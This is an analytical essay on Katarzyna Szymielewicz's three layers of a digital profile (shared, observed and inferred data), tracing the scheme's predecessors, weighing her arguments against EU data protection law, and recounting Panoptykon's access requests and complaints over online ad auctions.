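# Katarzyna Szymielewicz's essay on the three layers of your digital profile

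## What are the three layers, and who has used them?

The three layers of a digital profile are a way to sort the information that companies hold about a person online. The first layer is what the person shares, the second is what companies observe, and the third is what algorithms infer from the other two. The Polish lawyer Katarzyna Szymielewicz described the layers for English readers in early 2019, in an essay for the business news site Quartz, *Your digital identity has three layers, and you can only protect one*. She was then president of the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights organisation in Warsaw that she had co-founded. The foundation's own English version, "Three layers of your digital profile", is dated 18 March 2019. Szymielewicz argues that people control only the first layer, and that companies should ask people about themselves instead of guessing.

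A profile here is all the data that a company ties to one person or device. In *Śledzenie i profilowanie w sieci* ("Tracking and profiling online"), a Polish report for Panoptykon, Szymielewicz and Iwańska (2019) define profiling as the automated analysis of a user's behaviour to assess the person or infer certain traits. The data often pass from one company to another before this analysis. Data brokers collect information about people from banks, shops, insurers and other websites and sell it, usually without dealing with the people themselves. Acxiom, one of the largest, had by Szymielewicz and Iwańska's account gathered information on 700 million consumers, with an average of 3,000 items on each.

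The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed this trade in the European Union since May 2018. Article 15 lets people demand a copy of their data and an account of how the company uses it, which is known as an access request. The "controller", defined as whoever decides why and how to process the data, must answer.

### From baby photos to nappies

Szymielewicz's first layer is the data that people hand over, including profile details, public posts, private messages, likes, search queries, uploaded photos, online tests, events attended and websites visited. She calls these "conscious interactions", and a person could in principle have decided against any of them.

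The second layer consists of behavioural observations: where a phone is, when its owner is online, what they click on and how long they spend reading it, what they buy, how fast they type, and how their fingers move across the screen. Szymielewicz notes that some companies believe finger movements reveal emotions. In the Polish report, she and Iwańska add the phone's angle, its battery level and words spoken near a microphone. People generate all of this data by using the device, without entering it themselves.

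For the third layer, algorithms compare one person's data with other people's and use the correlations they find to make predictions about that person. Szymielewicz's example is a parent who posts photos of a newborn. The parent chooses what to post but doesn't control the resulting prediction that someone might need to order nappies, because the parent can't see the algorithm that produces it. If earlier users who posted baby photos later bought nappies far more often than everyone else, the system can mark the new poster as a likely buyer too. The prediction is statistical, so an aunt who posts the same photo might well get the same label.

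Szymielewicz lists more sensitive things that profiling algorithms try to guess, including a person's weaknesses, IQ, addictions and illnesses, and whether they are about to separate from a partner. She and Iwańska stress that these are suppositions, and that they describe a "statistical user" with a certain way of life more than any individual. Media agencies, which plan campaigns for advertisers, sort people into narrow categories such as "active lifestyle and SUV". Data brokers sell similar segments, along with a score for how likely the trait is to be present.

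The borders between the layers are less clear than this suggests. Szymielewicz puts visited websites in the first layer. People choose which pages to open, but tracking scripts log the visits without anyone reporting them, and her second layer includes "content you clicked on", so a click on a link to a news story could belong to either. Search queries are also hard to place. People type them on purpose, but to get an answer and probably not to inform advertisers, and the search that led to a page can go out to companies bidding for the advertising space on it. Mozilla Foundation's *What does artificial intelligence know about you?*, a later explainer with a video of Szymielewicz, moves visited sites to the second layer and leaves searches in the first.

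The second and third layers overlap in a similar way. Szymielewicz's second layer includes a "detailed understanding" of a person's intimate and professional relationships, which companies get by noticing which devices spend the night in the same house or the day in the same office. Companies observe the locations but infer from them that two people are a couple, and by her definitions that inference looks more like part of the third layer.

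### What login times give away

Szymielewicz and Iwańska work through a real case in the Polish report. A Panoptykon employee had received activity records from their e-mail provider, and a volunteer, Marcin Antas, turned the records into charts. The raw table lists exact login times, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), the browser, the operating system and some hardware settings. But over a longer period, the records show a pattern, with logins peaking at 15:00 and none at all between 26 August and 6 September. Szymielewicz and Iwańska read the peak as a sign that the employee often used the account during working hours, and the gap as a holiday.

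Each login is an observation, since the provider's computers recorded an actual event. The peak and the gap come from counting those logins, so anyone who counted would find the same ones. "Holiday" is an inference, and a sensible one for late August, but the same gap would appear if the employee had been ill or had used another address for a while. Some of the other inferences are much less certain. The records also show which web pages the employee came from when opening the mailbox, and from these Szymielewicz and Iwańska conclude, perhaps not quite seriously, that the employee was bored on only two or three days.

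Szymielewicz and Iwańska place the exercise in the second layer, which their Polish report describes as the results of behavioural analysis. The Quartz essay defines that layer more narrowly and puts conclusions about a person in the third. The holiday is not a typical third-layer item either, because two people inferred it from a chart and what they knew about offices and summers, without comparing the employee with other users. A provider with millions of accounts could make that comparison automatically, by matching one login pattern against those of users whose jobs or travel plans it already knew, and could then store "office worker" in the profile. The charts are not evidence that this provider did so, but they show how little data such a guess needs. Szymielewicz and Iwańska also point out that e-mail is a fairly unintrusive service. A search engine or an ordinary mobile app has far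 richer behavioural data.

### Where the scheme came from

In an interview for Mozilla's 2019 Internet Health Report, Szymielewicz said she came up with the metaphor after hearing "for the hundredth time" the question of what is wrong if people publish their data themselves. She replied that people mostly do not make that choice. In her view, services lure them into sharing more than they would otherwise accept, and machines then observe and classify them in ways they can hardly imagine.

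Szymielewicz had spoken about related ideas for some years before the essay. In a talk on the "digital shadow", which the Panoptykon Foundation (2014) posted that May, she described how application logs and IP addresses that mean little separately can reveal a lot in combination, including things a person "never told anybody". That September she discussed "data shadows and digital dandruff" on a panel, and the foundation posted a video of it as *What if I have nothing to hide?* (2014). The foundation's *personal data* page also lists a talk from the 2015 re:publica conference, "Who is more real: me or my digital profile?"

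The three layers may be older than 2019. The Polish report of January 2019 updates and expands one that Panoptykon published in September 2017. Kotecka-Kral (2022) gives the earlier report's subtitle, which is about what the problem is, what will change in the law and what the future might look like, in *Elektroniczny obrót gospodarczy i jego bezpieczeństwo*, a set of University of Wrocław lecture slides on electronic commerce. The 2019 edition is the earliest that clearly includes the three layers.

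The underlying division is older still. The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011), a report produced with the consultancy Bain & Company, splits personal data into three kinds: "volunteered" data, which people create and explicitly share; "observed" data, which record what people do; and "inferred" data, which come from analysing the other two. The Forum dates these definitions to June 2010, nearly nine years before the Quartz essay.

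Martin Abrams, a former vice president at the data broker Experian who later worked on privacy policy, proposed a more detailed version in 2014 that added a fourth kind, "derived" data. According to the OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data*, Abrams was troubled that privacy rules presume people are somewhat aware that their data is being collected, when more and more data is created without that awareness. So Abrams graded each kind of data by how aware the person is likely to be, from high for provided data to low for inferred data, with derived data in between.

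| How the data arise | World Economic Forum, 2011 | Abrams, 2014 | Szymielewicz, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person gives them | Volunteered: social network profiles | Provided: registrations, posts, credit card purchases | Shared: posts, likes, searches, visited websites |
| Someone records them | Observed: mobile phone location | Observed: cookies, loyalty cards, time paused over a pixel | Observed: location, reading time, typing speed |
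| Simple calculation | No separate kind | Derived: average purchase per visit | No separate layer |
| Statistical conclusion | Inferred: credit scores | Inferred: fraud scores, risk of a disease | Inferred: need for nappies, illness, IQ |

Abrams's extra category, derived data, would have been useful for the e-mail records. It fits the 15:00 peak, which is calculated from raw log entries but doesn't involve guessing somebody's job.

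These distinctions have had legal consequences. The GDPR contains a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one service to another, but it covers only data that the person "provided". A working party of European data protection authorities had to decide what that word meant. It counted volunteered and observed data as provided, the OECD explains, and left out whatever a company derives or infers by further processing. The speaker biography at Privacy Conference 2018's *Martin Abrams* credits the taxonomy from Abrams's foundation with a part in drawing that line. In the terms of the Quartz essay, people can carry off the first two layers and must leave the third behind. (The right of access under Article 15 is a separate right.)

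Szymielewicz did not invent the three-way split, and her essay cites neither predecessor. Her idea of ranking the kinds of data also closely resembles Abrams's levels of awareness. Her contribution was to rank them by control and to address a different audience. The World Economic Forum wrote for companies and governments about data as an asset, which its report calls "the new 'oil'". Szymielewicz used much the same categories to answer people who think that privacy is a matter of being careful what you post. She also made comparison with other people central to the third layer, where the Forum's definition mentions only "analysis". This matters for her argument because it means that a person's own caution cannot determine what a company concludes about them.

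### Who picked it up

The scheme probably spread largely because of its diagram, a set of rings with the person's own disclosures in the middle and the machine's conclusions on the outside. Antas prepared the data for it, and Kamil Śliwowski of the Polish group Otwarte Zasoby designed it. *A Model for Your Data Double* (Cheung, May 2019) is a short lesson built around the diagram for Digital Tattoo, a University of British Columbia site about online identity. Readers work outward through the rings, then answer questions about what they think tracking algorithms have concluded about them and whether anything in the diagram surprised them. In Wrocław, Kotecka-Kral used the 2017 report as the main source on tracking for a 2019/2020 lecture and recommended the 2019 edition as further reading.

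Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used the scheme twice, first in the 2019 interview and later in the explainer. Several readers who commented on the interview offered advice about the first layer, such as giving websites a false date of birth or disclosing as little as possible. One reader's complaint, that YouTube recommends similar videos for years after a single click on an interesting thumbnail, fits the third layer better. Panoptykon announced the explainer's video in September 2021 under the title *Mozilla explains what does AI know about me* (2021). The explainer adds an example to the second layer, a smart fridge that logs a door held open for three minutes at two in the morning. The Mozilla Foundation also calls the third layer "inferred data", the term the World Economic Forum had used ten years earlier.

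A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards, considered the diagram's categories but did not adopt them. In March 2019 the group was drawing up a shared vocabulary for describing how organisations handle personal data. Harshvardhan Pandit, a doctoral researcher in Dublin, wrote to Panoptykon two days after the date on the essay's English version to ask about reusing the categories. Panoptykon replied that its content was under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone adapt a work if they release the result on the same terms. Pandit (2019) told the group in *dpvcg-ACTION-34 more/alternate data categories from Panoptykon* that this was incompatible with the plain attribution licence, CC BY, that the project needed. The Polish report of January 2019, which contains a version of the same diagram, does carry a CC BY licence.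 The licence may not have mattered much, since Pandit found the three-way split interesting but did not think the group needed the categories "per-se".

The group ended up closer to the older terms. According to Pandit (2023), its vocabulary had entries for observed, derived and inferred data by October 2023, and Pandit proposed adding "provided". Pandit was responding to a table then circulating on LinkedIn, whose categories and examples match those of Abrams. Even with four categories and a set of sub-categories, Pandit, a specialist, found parts of the table confusing and asked, for instance, why a credit card purchase and a paid bill should fall under different headings.

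Academic papers seem to cite the Quartz essay rarely, if at all, and recent policy work still uses the older terms. infoDOCKET's *Mapping Relevant Data Collection Mechanisms for AI Training* (2025) gives the outline of an OECD paper on where AI developers get their training data. The outline's first heading for data that come directly from individuals and organisations is "provided and observed data".

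## Why control inferences, and does the argument hold?

In the Quartz essay, Szymielewicz uses the layers to argue that companies should build profiles differently. She writes that banks, employers and public authorities use people's data to make decisions about them, and trust it more than what those people say about themselves. Algorithms rely on statistical correlations, so they can misjudge anyone unusual, and companies have no market incentive to fix individual mistakes. People can hold back some data, but they can't stop a machine from drawing conclusions from the rest. She proposes persuading companies to show people their profiles, ask questions instead of guessing, and respect the answers.

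Szymielewicz makes two complaints that need different remedies. One is that profiles are wrong, so people need a way to correct them. The other is that profiles are right about things people wanted to keep private. Correction is useless there, and people need a way to stop companies from making or using the inference. In the essay she calls the online profile a "caricature", but about a year after the GDPR took effect she told the interviewer Maciej Chojnowski that internet companies can discover "what I really think" with great accuracy. Her answer to the Internet Health Report is probably the safest of the three. Asked whether profiles are inaccurate, she said "Who knows?", because nobody outside the companies sees them in full.

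### Do guesses decide anything important?

In Austria, for example, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) recounts that Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud, and that a Dutch court found the company had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention in three of the cases. The British Home Office used software that graded visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. It dropped the tool in 2020 under threat of a court ruling.

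So the premise is sound, but these examples involve credit files, ride data and nationality. They don't show that a bank or a border officer uses the likes, clicks and typing speeds in Szymielewicz's diagram. Szymielewicz moves from advertising profiles to loans and visas as if the same profile were used for all of them. She also attributes binding decisions to "big data and algorithms, not people", while the Mozilla Foundation's later explainer more cautiously describes algorithms that assist the people who decide on mortgages, university places and insurance.

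Her point about unusual people follows from how statistical models work. A model that labels 95 per cent of people correctly will still mislabel 50,000 in a million, and these tend to be people whose data resemble those of a group they don't belong to. But the model should be compared with whatever would replace it. A loan officer who judges applicants by their manner and accent also misjudges unusual people, and leaves less of a record to check.

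The claim about incentives works for advertising and less well for credit. An advertiser who shows nappies to the wrong person loses a fraction of a cent, so nobody will pay staff to hear that person's objection. A lender who turns away a reliable borrower loses far more. If a loan earns €300 when the borrower repays and costs €3,000 when they don't, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above about 9 per cent. But among applicants with a 15 per cent risk, 85 in 100 would have repaid. A perfectly reliable review at €50 each would earn the lender about €205 per applicant, whereas refusing them all on the score alone earns nothing. The incentive to review shrinks as reviews get more expensive or less informative. Real reviews are much less reliable than the one in this example, and lenders may reasonably skip them.

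Szymielewicz's most dramatic example is wrong as she states it. She writes that China's social credit system ranks "every citizen" on their interactions, online activity and public appearances. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, disputed that picture in *Untrustworthy* (2019), and Drinhausen and Brussee (2021), in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, likewise found no single national score. They describe a mix of government records and blacklists, aimed largely at companies, along with local experiments. Some towns did give residents points, and the penalties she mentions have a basis in fact, since people on the courts' list of judgment defaulters can lose access to high-speed trains and expensive private schools. But people get onto that list by failing to comply with a court judgment, which requires no algorithmic inference, so the example does little to show the dangers of inferred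 data.

### What withholding data can and cannot do

Szymielewicz says that people control only the first layer. Yet two of the precautions she recommends, blocking tracking scripts and denying apps access to location, cut off data in the second layer. Her stronger point is that data scientists fill in the gaps in a profile, according to the abstract of *Dark side of your digital profile*, her May 2019 talk at the Berlin conference re:publica.

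Language models have made this easier to test. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2024) used them to infer eight traits, including location, income, age and relationship status, from the comments in 520 public Reddit profiles. Human readers had already labelled the profiles, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums. The best model, GPT-4, matched the labels with its first guess about 85 per cent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the human cost. In one example, the model inferred that a commenter lived in Melbourne from a mention of waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, a manoeuvre associated with the city. Accuracy fell when a commercial anonymisation tool removed obvious identifiers, but much of it remained. The test counted only traits that the human readers had felt fairly sure about, so the figure doesn't apply to people who reveal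 little, and the labels were themselves informed guesses. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The result supports a limited version of Szymielewicz's claim: leaving out your city doesn't hide it if you write freely about your commute, though writing less still gives a model less information to use.

### What if companies simply asked?

Asking would help the aunt who gets nappy advertisements because she posted a photo of her nephew. She can say she has no baby, which benefits both her and the advertiser. But someone whom an algorithm has correctly marked as ill or addicted must confirm the guess, lie, or say nothing. Confirming it turns a probability into a fact and moves it from the third layer to the first. Szymielewicz writes that these algorithms exist to guess "things that you are not likely to willingly reveal", so asking people is a poor substitute for them.

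Silence may not protect that person either. *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), by the law professor Scott Peppet, explains why. If an insurer asks about health and the healthiest customers answer gladly, the insurer can assume the worst about everyone who doesn't. The next healthiest then have a reason to answer too, and this continues until refusing amounts to admitting poor health. "Respect our answers" would therefore have to include respecting a refusal, without guessing the answer. Companies would have little reason to adopt this limit on profiling voluntarily.

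Companies have decent reasons to infer information about people instead of asking for it. Szymielewicz told the Internet Health Report that users would be the best auditors of their profiles because they have an economic interest in not being judged on incorrect data. But they have just as strong an interest in hiding correct data that count against them, so a bank can't detect fraud by asking customers whether they commit it. People also don't want to fill in a questionnaire before reading the news, and they may not know what a company wants to predict, such as whether they will repay a loan in three years. Money is another reason. Szymielewicz and Iwańska acknowledge that the privacy dispute depends on which way of funding online content people will support, and whether they can imagine funding it without targeted advertising.

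Companies also have reasons for secrecy. A rival could copy a published model, and a fraudster who knew which signals trigger a check could avoid them. Szymielewicz accepts that companies may protect their code and algorithms, and asks only for the data they generate about a person. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully protect the model, since anyone who collects enough scores together with the underlying data can reconstruct a fair part of it.

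### How far EU law reaches inferences

Szymielewicz presents the GDPR as proof that her remedy isn't naive, because it gives people a right to verify the profiles companies hold. The regulation does cover inferences, since its definition of profiling mentions predictions about work, finances, health and behaviour. But some of the rights it grants help more than others.

| Right in the GDPR | Does it reach inferred data? | Main limit |
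|---|---|---|
| Access, Article 15 | Yes | Trade secrets and other people's rights can narrow the answer |
| Rectification, Article 16 | Yes | A probability is hard to prove wrong |
| Portability, Article 20 | No | Covers only data the person "provided" |
| Objection, Article 21 | Yes | Unconditional only for direct marketing |
| Automated decisions, Article 22 | Yes, when they drive a decision | The decision must have serious effects and lack real human involvement |

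Portability is narrower than access because it is meant to help people switch services, and a company that had to pass on its inferences would be giving a competitor some of its analysis. Access is meant to let people check what a company is doing with their data, which they can't do without seeing what it has concluded about them. In its 2023 guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, therefore lists credit scores and the results of personalisation among the data people can request. Its 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users sort data into provided, observed and inferred, almost exactly as Szymielewicz does. The board adds that a platform that labels someone with a political or religious belief is processing sensitive data even if the label is wrong.

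Sensitive data get stricter protection, which the EU Court of Justice extended to some inferences in August 2022. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The court ruled that a partner's name is sensitive when readers can deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. The same protection would cover much of what Szymielewicz worries about, such as guesses about illness and addiction, though generally not guesses about IQ or an approaching break-up.

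Rectification is the right closest to her idea of telling companies the truth, but it works badly for predictions. In its 2018 guidelines on profiling, the working party that preceded the board gave the example of a doctor's computer that puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. Even if the patient never develops it, the label wasn't inaccurate, since it only stated a likelihood. The patient can add a statement with further details, but the doctor needn't delete the label. However, a person can make a company stop profiling them for direct marketing by objecting, whether the profile is right or wrong. The essay doesn't mention this right to object, although the right deals with her harder case better than correction does.

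Article 22 matters most for loans and jobs. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only supplied scores and left decisions to the banks. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not count as making a decision, and the bank would be unable to explain the score to the applicant.

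In the Austrian phone customer's case, C-203/22, the court ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. The ruling gives Szymielewicz much of the transparency she asked for, but only for automated decisions with serious effects. It also leaves open whether the company should have made the inference at all.

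Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, addressed that question in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they supply. In their view, EU case law mostly leaves the quality of assessments of people to other areas of law. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputations or are hard to verify, when important decisions depend on them. The company would have to justify the inference in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. People could challenge the inference afterwards.

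This proposal addresses both of Szymielewicz's complaints. A guess about creditworthiness would fail if the method were unreliable, and even an accurate guess about a pregnancy could fail because an employer shouldn't be making it. The word "reasonable" is hard to apply, because regulators would have to decide what it means in each industry, such as whether a lender may use a postcode to decide on a loan. A lender could fairly reply that dropping a predictive signal raises prices for other borrowers. Still, the inferences would have to be justified by the company, which is the party that knows how the model works. EU law contains no general right of this kind.

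### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers are currently more likely to narrow the existing rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection") that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. Final negotiations can start only then, so the GDPR's existing rules still apply.

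The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. That could have exempted some profiles from access requests. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected the change.

The Commission would also let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposal to earlier cases, including one in which Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems matched, paid and rated them. An Amsterdam appeal court upheld their claims in 2023. Under the proposal, Uber could have argued that the drivers were gathering evidence for an employment dispute. According to the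 law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities want any refusal to depend on abusive intention instead. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), moved towards that test but still treated requests intended to harm a court case as abuse. The October position would simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

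The Commission would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups of which Szymielewicz was once vice-president, warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) noted that a first Council compromise had dropped the change, but the Commission's version remains part of the negotiations.

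### From conversation to limits

Szymielewicz herself pointed out a weakness in even a generous right of access. In the essay she wrote, "Instead of manipulation, let's have a conversation." But in the abstract of her re:publica talk a few months later, she wrote that if companies revealed every log and observation, people would be unable to process or verify them, and that the imbalance of power and information "makes this conversation impossible". This is a serious problem for her remedy, because she had asked for disclosure so that people could check their profiles.

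The American law professor Daniel Solove had made a broader version of this objection in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). One person deals with far too many organisations to manage each one separately. People also can't judge the risk of handing over a piece of data when the harm comes from combining it with other data, perhaps years later. Solove doesn't want to abolish individual rights, but thinks they can't be the main way to protect privacy.

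Salomé Viljoen, also a law professor, goes further in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that data are valuable to companies largely because one person's data help them predict other people's behaviour. In the nappy example, the new parent had no say in what earlier parents shared. Even perfect control over one's own profile would not change that, and each honest correction would improve guesses about everyone else. Viljoen therefore wants collective, democratic decisions about which uses of data to allow. Szymielewicz's account of the third layer lends support to this approach because it emphasises comparison, though her essay ends with individuals talking to companies.

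Szymielewicz had never relied on persuasion alone. The Panoptykon Foundation filed a GDPR complaint against Google in January 2019, and she told the Internet Health Report that the task was to "convince or compel" companies. The foundation also takes credit for a Polish law that gives people the right to an explanation of how a bank assessed their creditworthiness. She went further in the interview with Chojnowski, saying that the business model itself had to change and calling for social networks and databases that citizens control, which is close to Viljoen's position. She still wanted three more years to see what the GDPR would do.

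By 2021 the emphasis had shifted, and the Panoptykon Foundation welcomed a European Parliament committee's support for protecting people by default from tracking and profiling in advertising and content ranking. With such a default, nobody has to read a profile, correct it or trust the company that made it. The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, provides only part of this protection. It bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, or on any profiling of users they know to be minors, and requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling for other advertising to adults remains legal if it meets the GDPR's conditions.

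## What did advertising companies disclose when asked?

Between May and December 2018, the Panoptykon Foundation sent access requests to Google, leading data brokers and other online advertising companies to find out whether people could verify and correct their marketing profiles. Most refused to hand over personal data, saying they had difficulty identifying the person who was asking, according to *Panoptykon files complaints against Google and IAB* (2019), which the foundation wrote as a guest author for EDRi. The difficulty follows from how the companies recognise individuals when choosing advertisements for them in real-time bidding, the automated auction of advertising space that runs while a web page loads.

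### Inside the auction

In their Polish report, Szymielewicz and Iwańska describe an ad auction from start to finish. When a browser connects to a page, the site checks whether the visitor is already in its database and, if not, assigns them a number. It then alerts an ad server, which passes the number and other details to a supply-side platform, the software that sells ad space for publishers. The platform offers the slot on an ad exchange, and the exchange sends a bid request to demand-side platforms, which buy ad space for advertisers.

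Each demand-side platform looks up the number in its own database. It can also get more data from outside suppliers, such as which pages the person has just visited and whether they were comparing prices. It compares the result with a "look-alike", a media agency's description of the likely customer based on past purchases and statistics about other people. The better the match, the more the platform bids. The highest bidder shows its advertisement and may store the visitor's data. The whole process takes about 200 milliseconds, and the average slot sells for $0.0005.

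The request leaves out names and postal addresses, which are of little use to advertisers, but it can include data from all three layers of Szymielewicz's scheme.

| Item in the bid request | Always there? | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's number | Yes | None, but it ties the other items together |
| Address of the page | Yes | Shared or observed |
| Search query or previous page that led there | Yes | Shared or observed |
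| Category of the page, such as "pregnancy" | Yes | None at first, since it describes the page |
| Location and IP address | If the seller has them | Observed |
| Year of birth and gender | If the seller has them | Shared or inferred |
| Interests | If the seller has them | Usually inferred |

Every bidder receives the visitor's data, though only one wins. Dozens or hundreds of platforms may compete on one exchange, and an ad slot is often offered on several exchanges at once. The rules of the largest exchanges, including Google's, let only the winner keep the data. The losers may not combine it with other information or use it for profiling. Szymielewicz and Iwańska point out that this is only a contract term, and it is unclear whether or how the exchanges enforce it. A company can also satisfy the rule by bidding high enough to win once, which would cost half a cent even at ten times the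 average price. It then has the visitor's data on file for every later auction.

### A reply from Interia

Panoptykon mentions "a number of" access requests, but its Polish report doesn't include a count or the names of the companies that refused. "Most" could therefore mean six refusals out of ten or 19 out of 20. It is also unclear what Google sent back. Szymielewicz and Iwańska say that Google and Facebook let users manage their advertising profiles on a settings page, but that neither company reveals everything it uses, especially data from brokers.

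The best-documented reply came from Interia, one of Poland's largest news sites. IAPP's *Disclosing information on behavioral profiles* reconstructs the case from the Polish data protection authority's decision. In July 2018 a woman from the Panoptykon Foundation asked Interia which marketing categories it had assigned to her through cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. She also asked what other data it had combined with them. Interia confirmed her identity, obtained her assurance that she hadn't interfered with the cookies, and established that she didn't use an ad blocker. It then sent her information about its data processing, but no profile. She asked again, got another incomplete answer, and complained to the authority in January 2019.

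Interia couldn't give a consistent account of its own advertising, even though identification was not an obstacle. Its privacy policy described profiling, but the company eventually told the authority that it had not profiled her or put her in any segment. In October 2021 the authority ordered Interia to disclose her marketing categories or state plainly that it had none. It also expected Interia to explain that other companies' scripts on its pages might be profiling readers.

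Interia did not challenge the decision, but said it couldn't supply the profile. According to Hogan Lovells' *Polish DPA says data subjects have the right to be informed*, it explained that advertising companies create the profiles and that it sees only aggregate data about groups. Three and a half years after her first request, the reader still hadn't received the profile that the ruling entitled her to. Interia's explanation is plausible, since some Polish sites list as many as 700 advertising partners. But a publisher chooses its partners and collects readers' consent for them.

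### The catch-22

Data brokers and bidders have a different difficulty, because they usually don't deal directly with the people they profile. Suppose Anna writes to a broker under her own name. The broker's database lists her browser and her supposed interests under a number, without her name. She could send the number instead, but only if she knows that this broker exists and which of the many cookies in her browser belongs to it. Panoptykon called this a "catch 22", because the companies single people out by identifiers they keep from those people. Its complaint against the trade body IAB Europe, Panoptykon Foundation's *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* (2019) ("Complaint about unlawful processing of personal data"), adds that companies very often refuse even when someone supplies an online identifier, arguing that it isn't enough to identify a particular person.

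The companies have reason to be careful, because sending Anna's browsing history to someone else would breach the GDPR. Her husband may use the same laptop, and anyone who copied the number could ask for her file. James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested this risk in *GDPArrrrr* (2019). With Knerr's permission, Pavur, her fiancé, requested her data from 150 organisations of many kinds. Of the 83 that said they held some, about a quarter sent it after seeing little more than an e-mail address and a phone number.

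Article 11 of the GDPR deals with this problem. A company needn't collect extra data just to identify people, and it can decline an access request if it shows that it can't tell whose data to send. But if the person supplies information that makes identification possible, the right of access applies again. In its 2023 guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board says a company that recognises a browser well enough to target behavioural advertising at it should also recognise it when the request comes through the company's own website. If the request comes by post or e-mail, the company can ask for the cookie number.

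A blanket refusal to disclose profiles seems hard to justify, because a broker could put a button on its website that reads its own cookie and shows the profile in the same browser. Shared computers would remain a problem, since the cookie shows that the person asking controls the browser but not that they are its only user. A copy of their passport wouldn't help, because the broker has no name to compare it with.

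An academic test from the same period produced somewhat better results. For *A Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising After the GDPR* (2019), Urban and colleagues sent requests to 38 companies that had tracked them online. Within the legal deadline, 21 disclosed some information and 13 sent a copy of the data. About a third therefore did what the law most plainly requires, though a copy of the data needn't include inferences. Companies with user accounts can disclose data much more easily than a broker with only a cookie number, because they can match the data to a login. For *What Twitter Knows* (2020), Wei and colleagues had 231 people download their Twitter data, which included the ads they had seen and the criteria advertisers had used to reach them.

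### Complaints about the design

Iwańska explains in EDRi's *Hide and Seek* (2022) that Panoptykon's experience with Interia convinced it that pursuing individual websites or advertising companies was pointless. On 28 January 2019 it had already filed complaints with the Polish authority against the organisations that set the rules, Google and IAB Europe. Szymielewicz was the complainant in both. Google runs one of the two main auction systems, Authorized Buyers, and the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB) created the other, OpenRTB. The complaints built on earlier ones that Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group and Michael Veale of University College London had brought in Ireland and Britain in September 2018.

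Lack of access to data was one of four points in Panoptykon's complaint against Google, although Mozilla's Internet Health Report describes it as a case about access. Panoptykon also argued that auctions send out more data than targeting requires, that the senders can't control what recipients do with it, and that these failings follow from the design of the system. In the parallel complaint against IAB Europe, it alleged breaches of seven articles of the GDPR, but not of Article 15, which contains the right of access. It cited the refused requests there as evidence of bad design. Panoptykon asked the authority to make the auctions comply with the law and to consider a fine, but did not ask for a copy of Szymielewicz's profile, so even a complete victory might not have shown her what companies had inferred about her.

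The IAB's list of page categories included "Incest/Abuse Support", and Google's included "eating disorders". The IAB replied that these labels describe web pages, not people. Szymielewicz (2019), in *Legal battle over online behavioural advertising widening*, answered that a library may mark an area "substance abuse" but may not put the same words on a person who enters it. Her comparison holds because the bid request puts the category next to the visitor's number. Without the number, a bidder would learn only what the page is about. Google said it forbids advertisers to target individuals by health, sexual orientation and similar categories (*Online ad industry rejects complaints of targeting users*, The Irish Times). That rule limits how advertisers choose an audience, but not what bidders can learn from the requests.

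IAB Europe (2019) compared itself to a road builder blamed for other people's speeding. It said that a technical standard can be used lawfully or unlawfully, and that the possibility of misuse doesn't prove that any occurs. It added that the whole purpose of its Transparency & Consent Framework, a set of rules for passing on people's choices about tracking, was to prevent misuse.

Szymielewicz accepted that the standard doesn't force anyone to send personal data. But the specification "strongly recommended" including user identifiers and said that leaving out recommended data could "dramatically diminish" a request's value. A road builder who put up signs recommending 200 kilometres an hour would share some of the blame for speeding. The framework also did little to restrain companies that received data. A company that managed consent had to report any recipient it believed was breaking the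 law, but it didn't have to stop working with them.

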